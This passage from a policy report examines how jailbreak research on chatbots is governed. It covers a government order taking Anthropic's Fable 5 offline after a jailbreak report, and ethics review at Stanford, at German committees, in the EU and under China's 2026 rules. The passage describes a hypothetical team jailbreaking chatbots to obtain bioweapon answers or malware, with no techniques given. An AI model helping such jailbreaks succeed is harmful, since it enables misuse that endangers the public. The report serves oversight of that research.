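### Did the report cause the order?

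Both sides agree that the order followed the report. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes Jassy's call as the trigger. However, Jassy was only one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that a second claimed jailbreak of Fable had also reportedly alarmed the administration. A hacker had announced a jailbreak soon after the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

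Officials put much of the blame on Anthropic's reaction. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that asking Moussouris for a review had not helped because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". The complaint is odd, since she sits on one of the Commerce Department's own advisory committees, and it suggests that a reviewer acceptable to both sides would have been hard to find.

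Other explanations have little to do with the jailbreak. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the immediate cause "hotly debated" and mentions a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had tried to label it a risk to military supply chains. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

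The report was probably the immediate trigger for the order, since officials began pressing Anthropic within a day of Jassy's call. But officials also say they would not have needed the order if Anthropic had withdrawn the model, so even by their account the report alone was not enough to cause it. The poor relationship between Anthropic and the government probably made a compromise harder, but most of what is known about the calls comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the story.

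Published rules would make it easier to tell whether a similar report could have the same effect again. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

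### The return of Fable

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train the new classifier.

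The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made several security commitments, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The broadcaster DW and the law firm Steptoe report that the company agreed to look for security risks in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The two sides negotiated these terms privately. The Atlantic Council objects in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that the next company therefore has no guidance on what might lead to such an order or how to end it.

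Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms partly support her warning, though Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier. In a later article, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while their adversaries carry on.

The settlement also changes what happens to a researcher's report. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. If the hypothetical university team sent its jailbreak to Anthropic, the company would decide how serious it was and whether officials needed to know. The students might then learn from the news, as Amazon's researchers presumably did, that their report had led to a model being taken offline.

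## Stanford's funding panel and Germany's committees for security-relevant research

Companies and governments hear about a jailbreak only after researchers have found it, and the researchers may have already published it. Reviews set up by Stanford University and Germany's research organisations can start much earlier. Their reviewers consider how other people might misuse the results, which a US IRB must leave out. Stanford's panel can delay a grant, but it reviews only projects that apply for certain Stanford money. The German committees cover every discipline, including computer security, but they mostly give advice and rely on researchers to ask for it. They reported 124 cases from 2016 to 2023, and the 2024 report on their work describes none in which researchers attacked an AI system.

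### How the Stanford panel works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) started in about 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its founders, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, argue in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that many ethics reviews focus only on research subjects because of the history of medical experiments on vulnerable people. They wanted to review risks to society and needed a way to make researchers take part. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but researchers often seek funding, so grants offered a way to involve them.

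Applicants send a statement of about a page with their proposal. Stanford University's instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, recommend that they describe each risk, name a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to something specific in their own project. For example, the risk might be that an employer or an authoritarian government uses a new sensing technology for surveillance. The principle might be that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment might be to keep all the data on the user's device.

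The panel began requiring a commitment because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Researchers sometimes do the same in the ethics statements of attack papers.

HAI first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members then read each proposal, including one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective. The panel includes philosophers, historians, sociologists and doctors as well as computer scientists. The readers write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the rating. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest ratings.

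Applicants whose projects cause little concern receive the comments and can go ahead. The others must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. The panel's chairs handle this correspondence so that the members who wrote the first comments can stay anonymous to their colleagues. HAI releases the money once the process is complete. If the panel and the applicants can't agree, the panel can recommend against funding, but HAI's leaders make the final decision.

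The design draws partly on Microsoft Research's ethics review programme, which has run since 2013 and considers effects on communities and societies. Microsoft doesn't mention that programme in its accounts of its DNA-screening study.

### The first 41 proposals

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the evaluation published in *PNAS*, reports that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. The panel asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects, 39% of the total, to reply to its concerns. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

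That could mean the discussions worked or the panel was too lenient. At least one member wanted to veto several projects, but the panel had never aimed to filter out every risky proposal. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that was not in the applicants' statement. Applicants mentioned dual use in 10 of the 35 statements, and panel members raised it in their comments on 8 projects.

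The team surveyed the 35 lead researchers of the seed projects, and 23 responded. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, including 67% of those who had been through further discussion. All respondents were willing to submit another project, though 37% of those whose projects had passed without further discussion would do so only if they had to.

Interviews with 16 researchers suggested that the review had a smaller effect. Only four could name a specific change they had made, and one of them had reorganised a whole project on sensing in buildings around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence work that had barely begun, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the review could have made a difference, but the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

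These answers probably make the panel look somewhat better than it is. A few researchers applied for the grants because of the ethics review, and nobody had measured the applicants' attitudes beforehand. The people who designed the panel also evaluated it, although they had outsiders do the interviews. Still, researchers' reports that the review changed their designs are more useful than the results most conferences can show. By comparison, Nishi and colleagues found changes to the research in only 17% of the flagged ICLR papers they traced, though they relied on the papers and not on researchers' own reports.

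One project in the preprint raised concerns about misuse, as attack research does. Its researchers wanted to build AI models for remote sensing (observing the Earth from a distance) to help with environmental problems. They acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance but argued that such states already had better data. Panel members replied that merely naming the possibility of malicious use "does not carry teeth", and suggested that the team find out how people in each area were currently being watched. They then approved the project without asking for a reply.

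### What the panel would miss

If the hypothetical university team applied to HAI for a grant to jailbreak commercial chatbots, it would have to explain before starting work how criminals might use its program and how it would address that risk. The panel could withhold the grant until the team agreed to precautions, such as warning the companies and keeping the code private for some months. A conference could ask for these precautions only after the code was online. However, the panel would never hear of a team that didn't need a grant.

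Stanford's division of work between the panel and the IRB also leaves a gap. According to Stanford University, the IRB handles risks to human subjects during a study, while the ESR handles risks to society after the study ends. A jailbreak program that slows down a chatbot for other customers harms people who aren't research subjects, and does so during the study. Read literally, the instructions assign that harm to neither body. A sensible panel member would probably raise it anyway, but the instructions don't prompt applicants to consider it.

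In the first year, 14 of the 35 seed statements discussed matters that belonged to the IRB, such as consent and data protection, and one researcher complained that the two reviews seemed to be the same thing at different stages. Because of this overlap, Stanford now tells applicants to leave such matters out.

The panel grew after the first year. According to Stanford's instructions, it reviewed more than 70 proposals for HAI, and Bernstein and colleagues were already working with other funders on campus to extend the review beyond AI. In July 2026 Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review* web page still described researchers as responsible for reducing the harm their work might do through field experiments, policy changes or new technologies, but it gave no figures for current reviews. In 2021 the founders hoped that other universities would adopt the idea and reported interest from companies,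 though that interest fell far short of a working panel that could delay a grant.

### The German test of "concern"

The German scheme grew partly out of the dispute over bird flu experiments that also influenced US policy. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German initials). The two organizations updated the recommendations in 2022.

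Research is security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. That definition covers a great deal of work, but the narrower category of research "of concern" includes only work whose results other people could misuse directly and whose potential harm is significant.

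A committee decides whether misuse would be direct by considering the skills, knowledge and equipment it would require. Misuse would not count as direct if a hostile government needed ten years of development to turn a chemical finding into a weapon, but misuse of working malware might.

The definition doesn't list pathogens or require anyone to handle a biological agent, so it applies to computational research as readily as to laboratory work. *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility* (DFG and Leopoldina, 2022) gives examples ranging from nuclear energy to linguistics, where research on speech recognition could help a government monitor conversations. It also includes cyber security, where researchers "often" build deliberately compromising hardware and software and break encryption to improve protection. German reviewers can therefore consider a jailbreak study without a new rule.

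### Who asks for advice, and who decides

By September 2024 Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which together advised more than 300 institutions. These figures come from *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), the fifth progress report of the joint committee that DFG and Leopoldina created to support the scheme. About a third of the institutions rely on an ethics commissioner instead of a permanent committee. In Bavaria, 15 universities share one committee, an arrangement similar to the federated review boards proposed for computer security.

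Researchers normally bring cases themselves. Under the joint committee's model rules, members of an institution "should seek advice" before starting a project with significant security-relevant risks. Some institutions go further, such as Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large national research centre, which requires consultation for security-relevant projects. Its external funding department helps enforce this.

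Funders can also send researchers to a committee. DFG expects applicants to check their projects for direct risks of misuse and, if they find any, to explain how the risks compare with the benefits and how they will reduce them. Applicants must attach a KEF's opinion if their university's rules require them to consult one. In some calls for proposals, on quantum technology and on the use of biological resources, the federal research ministry required applicants who found a risk of misuse to consult their institution's KEF if it had one.

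A KEF's opinion is generally advisory. The researchers remain responsible for deciding whether to go ahead, though at Jülich the centre's executive board makes the final decision. A negative opinion can still be hard to ignore, since a funder or an employer may read it. But a university team that pays for its own computing time could continue with a jailbreak study that a KEF had judged too dangerous, unless its university had a stricter rule.

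### What the committees have reviewed

The 124 cases over eight years amount to roughly one per committee. The true number is higher, because the joint committee collects cases by survey and many institutions don't answer. In the latest survey, 72 of 142 contact persons replied. The cases ranged from biology and engineering to psychology and political science, and no field accounted for more than 27 of them. The committees gave outright negative advice in nine cases.

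For 2022 and 2023, eleven committees reported at least 30 cases. Seven came from biology, six from engineering and two from computer science. The institutions didn't name the field for the other 15. The committees approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions. For instance, one committee wanted to see any risky results from experiments with potential pandemic pathogens before the researchers published them. Such a condition is useful because nobody has to predict at the outset exactly what the experiments will find.

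The committees advised against two projects entirely, both because of military links. One was an energy project that the committee regarded as cooperation on arms, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with China's military. Much of the committees' work now concerns foreign partners, export controls and universities' promises to do only civilian research. These issues are largely separate from the risk that a stranger could misuse a published paper.

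In a short passage on generative AI, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert worry that language models could help people carry out harmful plans with less effort and greater precision. They cite a study in which US military researchers used ChatGPT to draw up battle plans in simulations. They also discuss software that drug developers use to predict whether a molecule will be poisonous. Researchers changed its settings to look for highly toxic molecules, and within hours it had identified thousands of candidates, most of them previously unknown. Nobody had made these substances or tested whether they would work as weapons.

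The passage covers people using AI to cause harm, but not researchers who defeat an AI system's safeguards. None of the reviewed cases that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe involves such research either, though one of the cases without details might. Their nearest example is an illustration about attacking ordinary software rather than an AI system. A team uses AI to find flaws in the software of phones, laptops and Wi-Fi routers. The team wants to repair the flaws, but criminals could exploit them in devices that nobody updates.

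The toxicity study is closer in spirit to adversarial research, since the researchers used a well-meant AI system for a harmful purpose as a warning that this could be done. Some members of the joint committee later used the study to try out their key questions in a simulated consultation.

### The German questions applied to a jailbreak study

The joint committee's key questions come in three groups, the first of which helps researchers decide whether they need advice. The invented team would have to ask whether its project is security-relevant, whether any partners add to the risk, and whether the project might break the law. Because its program could help strangers obtain dangerous information, the team would have to answer yes to the first question and consult its KEF.

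The committee would then work through seven further questions.

| What the committee considers | Likely answer for the invented study |
|---|---|
| The aims of the researchers and any sponsors | To learn how safeguards fail; no outside sponsor |
| Whether it has the expertise to judge the risks | It needs someone who knows language models, and a biologist |
| Whether it can weigh benefits and risks yet | Only roughly, as the team has not found any jailbreaks |
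| Whether the risks are new | This depends on how the program compares with public attack tools |
| How likely direct misuse is | Likely for the code, much less so for advice about pathogens |
| The scale of the damage, and any countermeasures | Uncertain; companies can strengthen their safeguards |
| The harm from not doing the study | Developers may first learn of the weakness from criminals |

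The hardest question in the final group is whether third parties could very likely misuse the results directly and cause significant damage. Anyone can run the study's code, so misuse would be direct, but the damage depends on whether the chatbots produce anything that a criminal couldn't find elsewhere. The saved answers about biological weapons might be extremely harmful if they are accurate, but turning them into a weapon would take skill, materials and a laboratory. A committee could reasonably conclude that neither the code nor the saved answers meet both conditions.

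The answer would change if the team were looking for jailbreaks that made chatbots write working malware. Anyone using such a jailbreak would immediately have a finished tool that could do a lot of damage. The German test therefore distinguishes between some kinds of jailbreak research quite well, as long as the committee considers what an attack produces as well as how it works. It would also cover fewer minor jailbreaks than criteria borrowed from the US life sciences policy.

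The committee should also consider whether to review the project again once the risks are easier to judge. In this case it should probably let the experiments begin under a few conditions and require the team to return before it publishes. It could ask the team to test the program with harmless questions first, limit the number of requests it sends to live services, store the dangerous answers securely and warn the companies. By the second meeting, a biologist could have read a sample of the answers.

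All this assumes that the team goes to the committee. Computer scientists who have always marked ethics questions "not applicable" may not realise that the term "security-relevant research" covers their work. Their university also may not have a committee. Ruhr University Bochum is a major centre for computer security research, but in August 2024 it was still discussing whether to set one up.

### Misuse screening in EU research funding

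The European Union screens for potential misuse when researchers apply for funding. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must assess the ethics of their own project, including whether misuse of the results could endanger people, animals or the environment.

Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, independent experts could then check the applicants' answers, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and those who declared an issue had to explain it. Once a proposal was in line for funding, at least two outside experts usually screened it, and they could refer serious or complex cases for a fuller assessment. In the part of the programme run by the European Research Council, staff first decided whether proposals with no obvious issues needed expert screening.

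The advantage over the usual German arrangement is that someone other than the applicant reviews every proposal likely to be funded. A reviewer might notice risks that a team overlooked in its own jailbreak program. As at Stanford, though, the check covers only teams that apply for the funding.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it exempts AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

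### Is review before the work starts worth the trouble?

Early review is useful because a plan is much easier to change than a finished study. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the data couldn't act on the panel's advice, while the team still planning its work on buildings could rethink the whole project. Early review matters even more for attack research, because some of the harm can't be undone.

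Many researchers dislike the idea of a committee judging their work by its possible consequences. One engineer interviewed at Stanford feared that the panel's view of what was good for society would count toward the score that decides who gets funded. Another thought that ethical concerns about a technology made it more important to study, which is the same argument jailbreak researchers make.

Bernstein and colleagues reply that the panel doesn't threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for money elsewhere. This is true of one institute's grants, but would become less true with every funder that copied the panel, as the founders recognise. They suggest publishing clear principles for the panel's decisions. Germany leaves the decision with the researcher, whose freedom the constitution protects. The DFG and Leopoldina also remind researchers that abandoning a project can cause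 harm, for instance by blocking the development of protective measures.

Stanford's panel affects few projects, and Germany's committees often have little power over the projects they review. Advice is probably enough for most jailbreak research, because most teams want to avoid causing harm and will accept a reasonable suggestion, but it isn't enough for the rare team that is determined to publish something dangerous.

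Delay is a more practical complaint, since KEFs take between one week and three months to give an opinion. A week hardly matters, but three months would be as awkward for a jailbreak study as the 90-day review in the US life sciences policy. Committees could reduce the problem by approving a programme of testing once, with agreed limits. Researchers would then need to return only if they found something serious or wanted to exceed those limits. Stanford's panel reviews projects before the grant arrives, when many researchers would be waiting anyway, although HAI has to allow extra time for the review.

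Critics can also fairly ask whether a historian or a virologist is qualified to judge an attack on a language model. Under the key questions, a committee should bring in expertise it lacks, and the Leopoldina can appoint a specialist group in especially difficult cases. Good communication can also help. One Stanford panel asked researchers who study sea level how they would share their findings with indigenous communities living near ice sheets. The researchers explained that living near an ice sheet did not put those communities at greater risk from rising seas, and the panel accepted this and dropped the question.

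Attack research is harder to review, because the reviewer may need to know both how a model's safeguards work and what a dangerous answer looks like. KEF members also have their own teaching and research. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that members often reach their limits when a case requires them to learn a complex new field, and politicians now want them to assess foreign partners too.

The German committees may see few cases because research of concern is rare in universities, as the joint committee believes. But many researchers may also not know that there is anyone to ask, since the contact persons rated the visibility of their own committees at less than 50 out of 100 on average. Both explanations are probably partly right. An institution could test this by checking a random sample of projects that nobody had referred, as one of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested for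 conference papers.

Compulsory consultation would bring in more cases, but it might also encourage researchers to treat ethics as a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that this has already happened to some extent in reviews before research begins, mainly in work with human subjects. They would keep those reviews and add another afterwards. In attack research, a later review could check whether the team did what it promised and whether anyone had misused the code. It would come too late to help the people affected by that study, but the committee would learn how accurate its predictions were.

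In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford were arranging for researchers to report each year on changes that affected their original ethics statement. An annual report suits a three-year grant fairly well, but a jailbreak study can go from idea to preprint much faster. The team would need to tell its committee when it finds a serious attack rather than wait for the annual report.

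## China's 2026 rules on ethics review of AI research

In China, an ethics committee must approve AI research that carries ethical risks before the work starts, whoever funds it and whether or not it involves human subjects. A committee there could therefore block a jailbreak study, a power that Germany's advisory committees usually lack and US funding rules mostly don't provide. The current rules are the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services, which ten government departments adopted on 20 March 2026. The departments wrote them with the builders of AI systems in mind and dropped the draft's requirement that applicants assess misuse. A committee may consider how others could misuse a published attack, but the rules don't require it to.

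### The general measures of 2023

The AI rules build on general measures that took effect in December 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated these into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover research on people or laboratory animals, as well as research that directly involves neither but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

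The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the work on AI ethics. Its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the 2023 measures as the foundation and the 2026 measures as an adaptation of them to AI. The 2023 measures apply wherever the 2026 measures have no rule.

Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the new rules on 3 April in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They had taken effect two weeks earlier, on the day they were issued.

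The final rules differ from the August 2025 draft on several points of substance, and English readers can easily consult the wrong version. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft. The final Chinese text appears in the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Physics' newsletter, *清风物语* (2026), and the website Geopolitechs has published an unofficial translation of it in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

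| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | Eleven | Ten |
| Principles | Include intellectual property and accountability | Leave out both; add privacy and security |
| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that need one under the 2023 measures |
| Applicant's risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
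| Points of review | Five | Six, with privacy added |
| Outside service centres | No ban on reviewing the same project twice | May not do both the first and second review of a project |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on scientific progress | Adds laws on cyber security, data security and personal information |
| Local rules | Authorities must write them | Authorities may write them |

Most of the other changes concern wording or support for companies. The list of activities that need a second review is the same in substance.

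### Who needs approval

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI research. They seem to have to set up a committee only if that research touches ethically sensitive areas, because the final text refers back to the 2023 measures, which set that condition. Geopolitechs reads the rules slightly more broadly, as requiring a committee at any of these organisations that develops AI.

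Organisations without a suitable committee and researchers without an employer must use an outside service centre. Local authorities and ministries can set up these centres within existing organisations, with full-time staff. In other countries, such organisations and researchers often have nowhere to apply for review. *ADVERSA*, which was written by an independent researcher, could have been submitted to a centre in China, and might have been required to be.

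A project needs review if it takes place in China and may create ethical risks for human dignity or in any of the areas listed in the 2023 measures. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes a framework for "all artificial intelligence (AI) activities", which is too broad because projects without such risks don't need review.

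The project's leader has to recognise the risk and apply for ethics review. A computer scientist who sees no risk won't apply, which is also the main weakness of the German system. In China, however, the authorities can punish a researcher who should have applied and didn't.

### What the committee examines

Under the 2023 measures, a committee has at least seven members, some from other organisations. For AI research, the members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. The committee can invite outside advisers, who don't vote.

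Applicants describe their plan, funding, algorithms, data, test methods and expected users. They also submit a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee then concentrates on six points:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks
- fairness, including the choice of training data and protection against discrimination
- controllability, meaning that the system copes with unusual conditions and users can intervene
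- transparency about how the system works and what its risks are
- accountability, including logs that let others trace what happened
- privacy

The committee can approve the project, reject it or require changes. Under the Chinese text, if the committee requires changes, it must review the revised project before the team can begin. Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", which leaves out the second review.

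| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Committee's decision | 30 days after accepting the application, longer in complex cases |
| Appeal | 3 working days to file; 7 working days for a new decision if the grounds are sufficient |
| Second review by outside experts | 30 days |
| Follow-up | Generally at least every 12 months, or every 6 for projects on the expert list |
| Emergency review | Generally 72 hours; 36 hours for the committee's part if outside experts must also review the project |

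Two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but it goes to the full committee if there is any doubt or disagreement. Emergency review is for situations such as public emergencies, so a team that just wanted to publish quickly probably couldn't use it.

A 30-day wait would disrupt a jailbreak study much less than the 90 days in the US life sciences policy. The annual follow-up is less useful, since the team may have published by then. However, the project leader must promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the work. A team that unexpectedly found a serious jailbreak would arguably have to report it at once.

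The 2026 measures contain no fines of their own and refer to the four laws in the table of changes. The 2023 measures list the offences, which include starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and forging documents. Committee members can also face penalties for favouritism or neglect. Institutions are the first to investigate their own staff. It is unclear what penalty would apply to an unapproved jailbreak study that used no personal data and damaged no network.

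### The list for outside experts

Three kinds of project need a second review:

- developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- developing models, applications or systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

All three come from the 2023 list, which also has four biological and medical entries, such as research that alters the genes of human embryos.

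The organisation's own committee reviews the project first. If it approves, the organisation applies to the provincial authority or, for centrally run bodies, to a ministry. Under the 2023 measures, the authority appoints a panel with at least five experts in the field as well as specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the organisation's committee can take part, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion. The organisation's committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion.

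A project can skip the panel if it already has to go through registration or approval under China's rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, provided that process also covers ethics. The ministry says this spares companies extra work. Some of the most widely used AI systems, such as public chatbots, may therefore go through another regulator's procedure instead of the ethics panel.

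### A jailbreak study under the Chinese rules

If the invented team worked at a Chinese university, its project would probably need approval under the measures, because it is AI research and its questions about biological weapons could create a risk to life and health. The measures don't mention jailbreaks, red teaming or any other adversarial research, and they don't distinguish between building a model and attacking one.

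The team could argue that testing an existing model creates no new danger. That argument would be more convincing for a study that repeats well-known jailbreaks on an old model. Such a study might qualify for review by two committee members or need no review.

The argument would be harder to make in Chongqing. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's December 2024 guidelines, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, list activities that involve managing, developing, supplying or using AI as a separate category for review, and a jailbreak study uses AI.

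Whether the rules apply doesn't depend on who made the model. They cover a team in Shanghai that attacks an American chatbot but not a team in Boston that attacks a Chinese one. If the two teams work together, the 2023 measures require the project to pass whatever review each country requires. The American partner's IRB would usually have nothing to review, so the Chinese committee might be the only one to examine the plan.

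The study probably wouldn't go to the outside experts, because their list covers only the development of certain kinds of systems. The attack program the team is developing neither merges humans with machines nor sways public opinion.

Other attack research, such as the autonomous hacking agents that Happe and Cito surveyed, comes closer to needing a second review. The third entry covers highly autonomous systems for settings with risks to *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean either safety or security, so a cautious university could reasonably conclude that such an agent needs one. The second entry might apply to a team that trains a model to write propaganda to test defences against it.

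The list therefore sorts projects by what researchers build, which is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. A simple program that gets popular chatbots to write working malware might need only one review, even if it could do more damage than an experimental agent that needs two.

The six points of review also suit model developers better than researchers who attack models. A committee is supposed to ask whether the team can make its model robust, but the hypothetical team is looking for failures in the companies' models, which it doesn't control. Logs would help show how many attacks the team had sent to live services, but would also preserve the dangerous answers. The rules don't require the committee to include a biologist, so it would have to invite one to learn whether those answers were accurate.

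### Misuse of published methods

The most important change for attack research is to the risk assessment. The draft required applicants to consider the risks of "the intended use, misuse, and abuse of AI technology" (CSET's translation). In the final version, they assess the potential risks of the technology's "expected application".

The ministry did not mention the change in its official explanation. The departments may have thought that developers couldn't predict every abuse of a general-purpose system, or that the shorter phrase already covered foreseeable abuse. The difference may be small for most AI products, because their expected use can itself cause discrimination or a loss of privacy. But the expected use of a jailbreak program is to test and improve safeguards, so a team could answer the question truthfully without mentioning criminals, even though nearly all the danger comes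 from people who use the program for something else.

The committee can still raise the subject. It has to decide whether the project's benefits justify its risks, and the 2023 measures let it examine anything else it considers necessary. Those measures also require applicants to explain in what form they will announce their results. The 2026 list of application materials omits this, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a committee could ask. It could then refuse approval until the team agreed to withhold its code, which a US IRB would have no basis to demand.

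However, a committee could also comply with the measures without considering misuse. They have no provisions on warning the company whose model failed, the timing of a preprint, managed access or the storage of dangerous answers. The requirement to be open about how algorithms work might even lead a committee to favour publishing the attack program, though it was presumably meant for ordinary products.

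Separately from ethics review, China's industry ministry said in August 2026 that it would build up and use a database of security vulnerabilities in AI products (Jiang Huizi, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). Some jailbreaks might belong in the database, but the measures don't require an ethics committee to check that a team has reported them.

### How the committees work in practice

There is little public evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces and cities that already host national AI pilot zones. Its tasks include helping organisations set up committees, exploring how to create service centres and refining provincial rules. The legal duty to obtain approval thus came before much of the system for granting it was in place.

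By late August the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, according to a vice-minister quoted in Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that the ministry's research academy, CAICT, was still preparing a service centre.

Even the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which helped issue the 2023 measures, did not unveil its own academic ethics review committee until July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌*). It may have used other arrangements before then.

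Organisations must report on their committees' work to a national platform by the end of each March, so reports covering the first months of the AI rules are due in March 2027. The measures don't require anyone to publish these reports. There seems to be no public information on how many AI projects the committees have reviewed or refused, or on whether any were jailbreak studies. The German committees, by contrast, publish a modest record that shows what kinds of research they discuss.

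### Reach, paperwork and independence

*Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes the Chinese expert Wei Yiming, who called the 2026 measures an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the country's ethics system. The measures have two clear advantages for overseeing attack research that a conference cannot offer. Companies and independent researchers need approval as well as universities, and they need it before they send any attacks or write any code.

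One drawback of the rules is the paperwork they require. Geopolitechs describes the procedure as "quasi-administrative" and compares the continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. Two doctoral students with a month-long project can't employ people to prepare risk assessments and emergency plans, as a large company can. The service centres are partly meant to help smaller organisations, but they could also make it easier for applicants to buy standard documents instead of writing their own, much as some authors at USENIX Security copied their ethics statements from other papers.

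Vague criteria make that more likely. At the first conference of a new national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan argued that the field had plenty of agreement but too little action, and that ethical principles were hard to apply because they lacked concrete standards of measurement (Liu, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). Without such standards, two committees could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak. The society plans to work on guidelines and standards, and the measures allow scientific associations to write detailed rules for their own fields. An association of security researchers could use that power to add questions about disclosure and the release of code.

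The rules also have political content. In its summary of the draft, CSET says the committees must confirm that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The measures use the broader term "public order", so this is CSET's interpretation, but the separate entry for models that can mobilise public opinion supports it. A committee that can stop a dangerous experiment might also be able to block a study of how chatbots can be made to discuss censored subjects. Such a study could reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards without endangering anyone.

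The committees' independence is also doubtful. The organisation that wants to do the research provides the committee's staff, offices and money. The measures require it to protect the committee's independence but don't specify how, and appeals go back to the same committee. Members from other organisations may help, as may the ban on service centres reviewing a project twice. But CAICT is a research arm of the ministry that leads AI ethics policy, so its planned centre would be independent of the applicant but not of the government. The outside panel is the main check on committees that approve their employers' projects too readily, but most jailbreak studies would never reach the panel.
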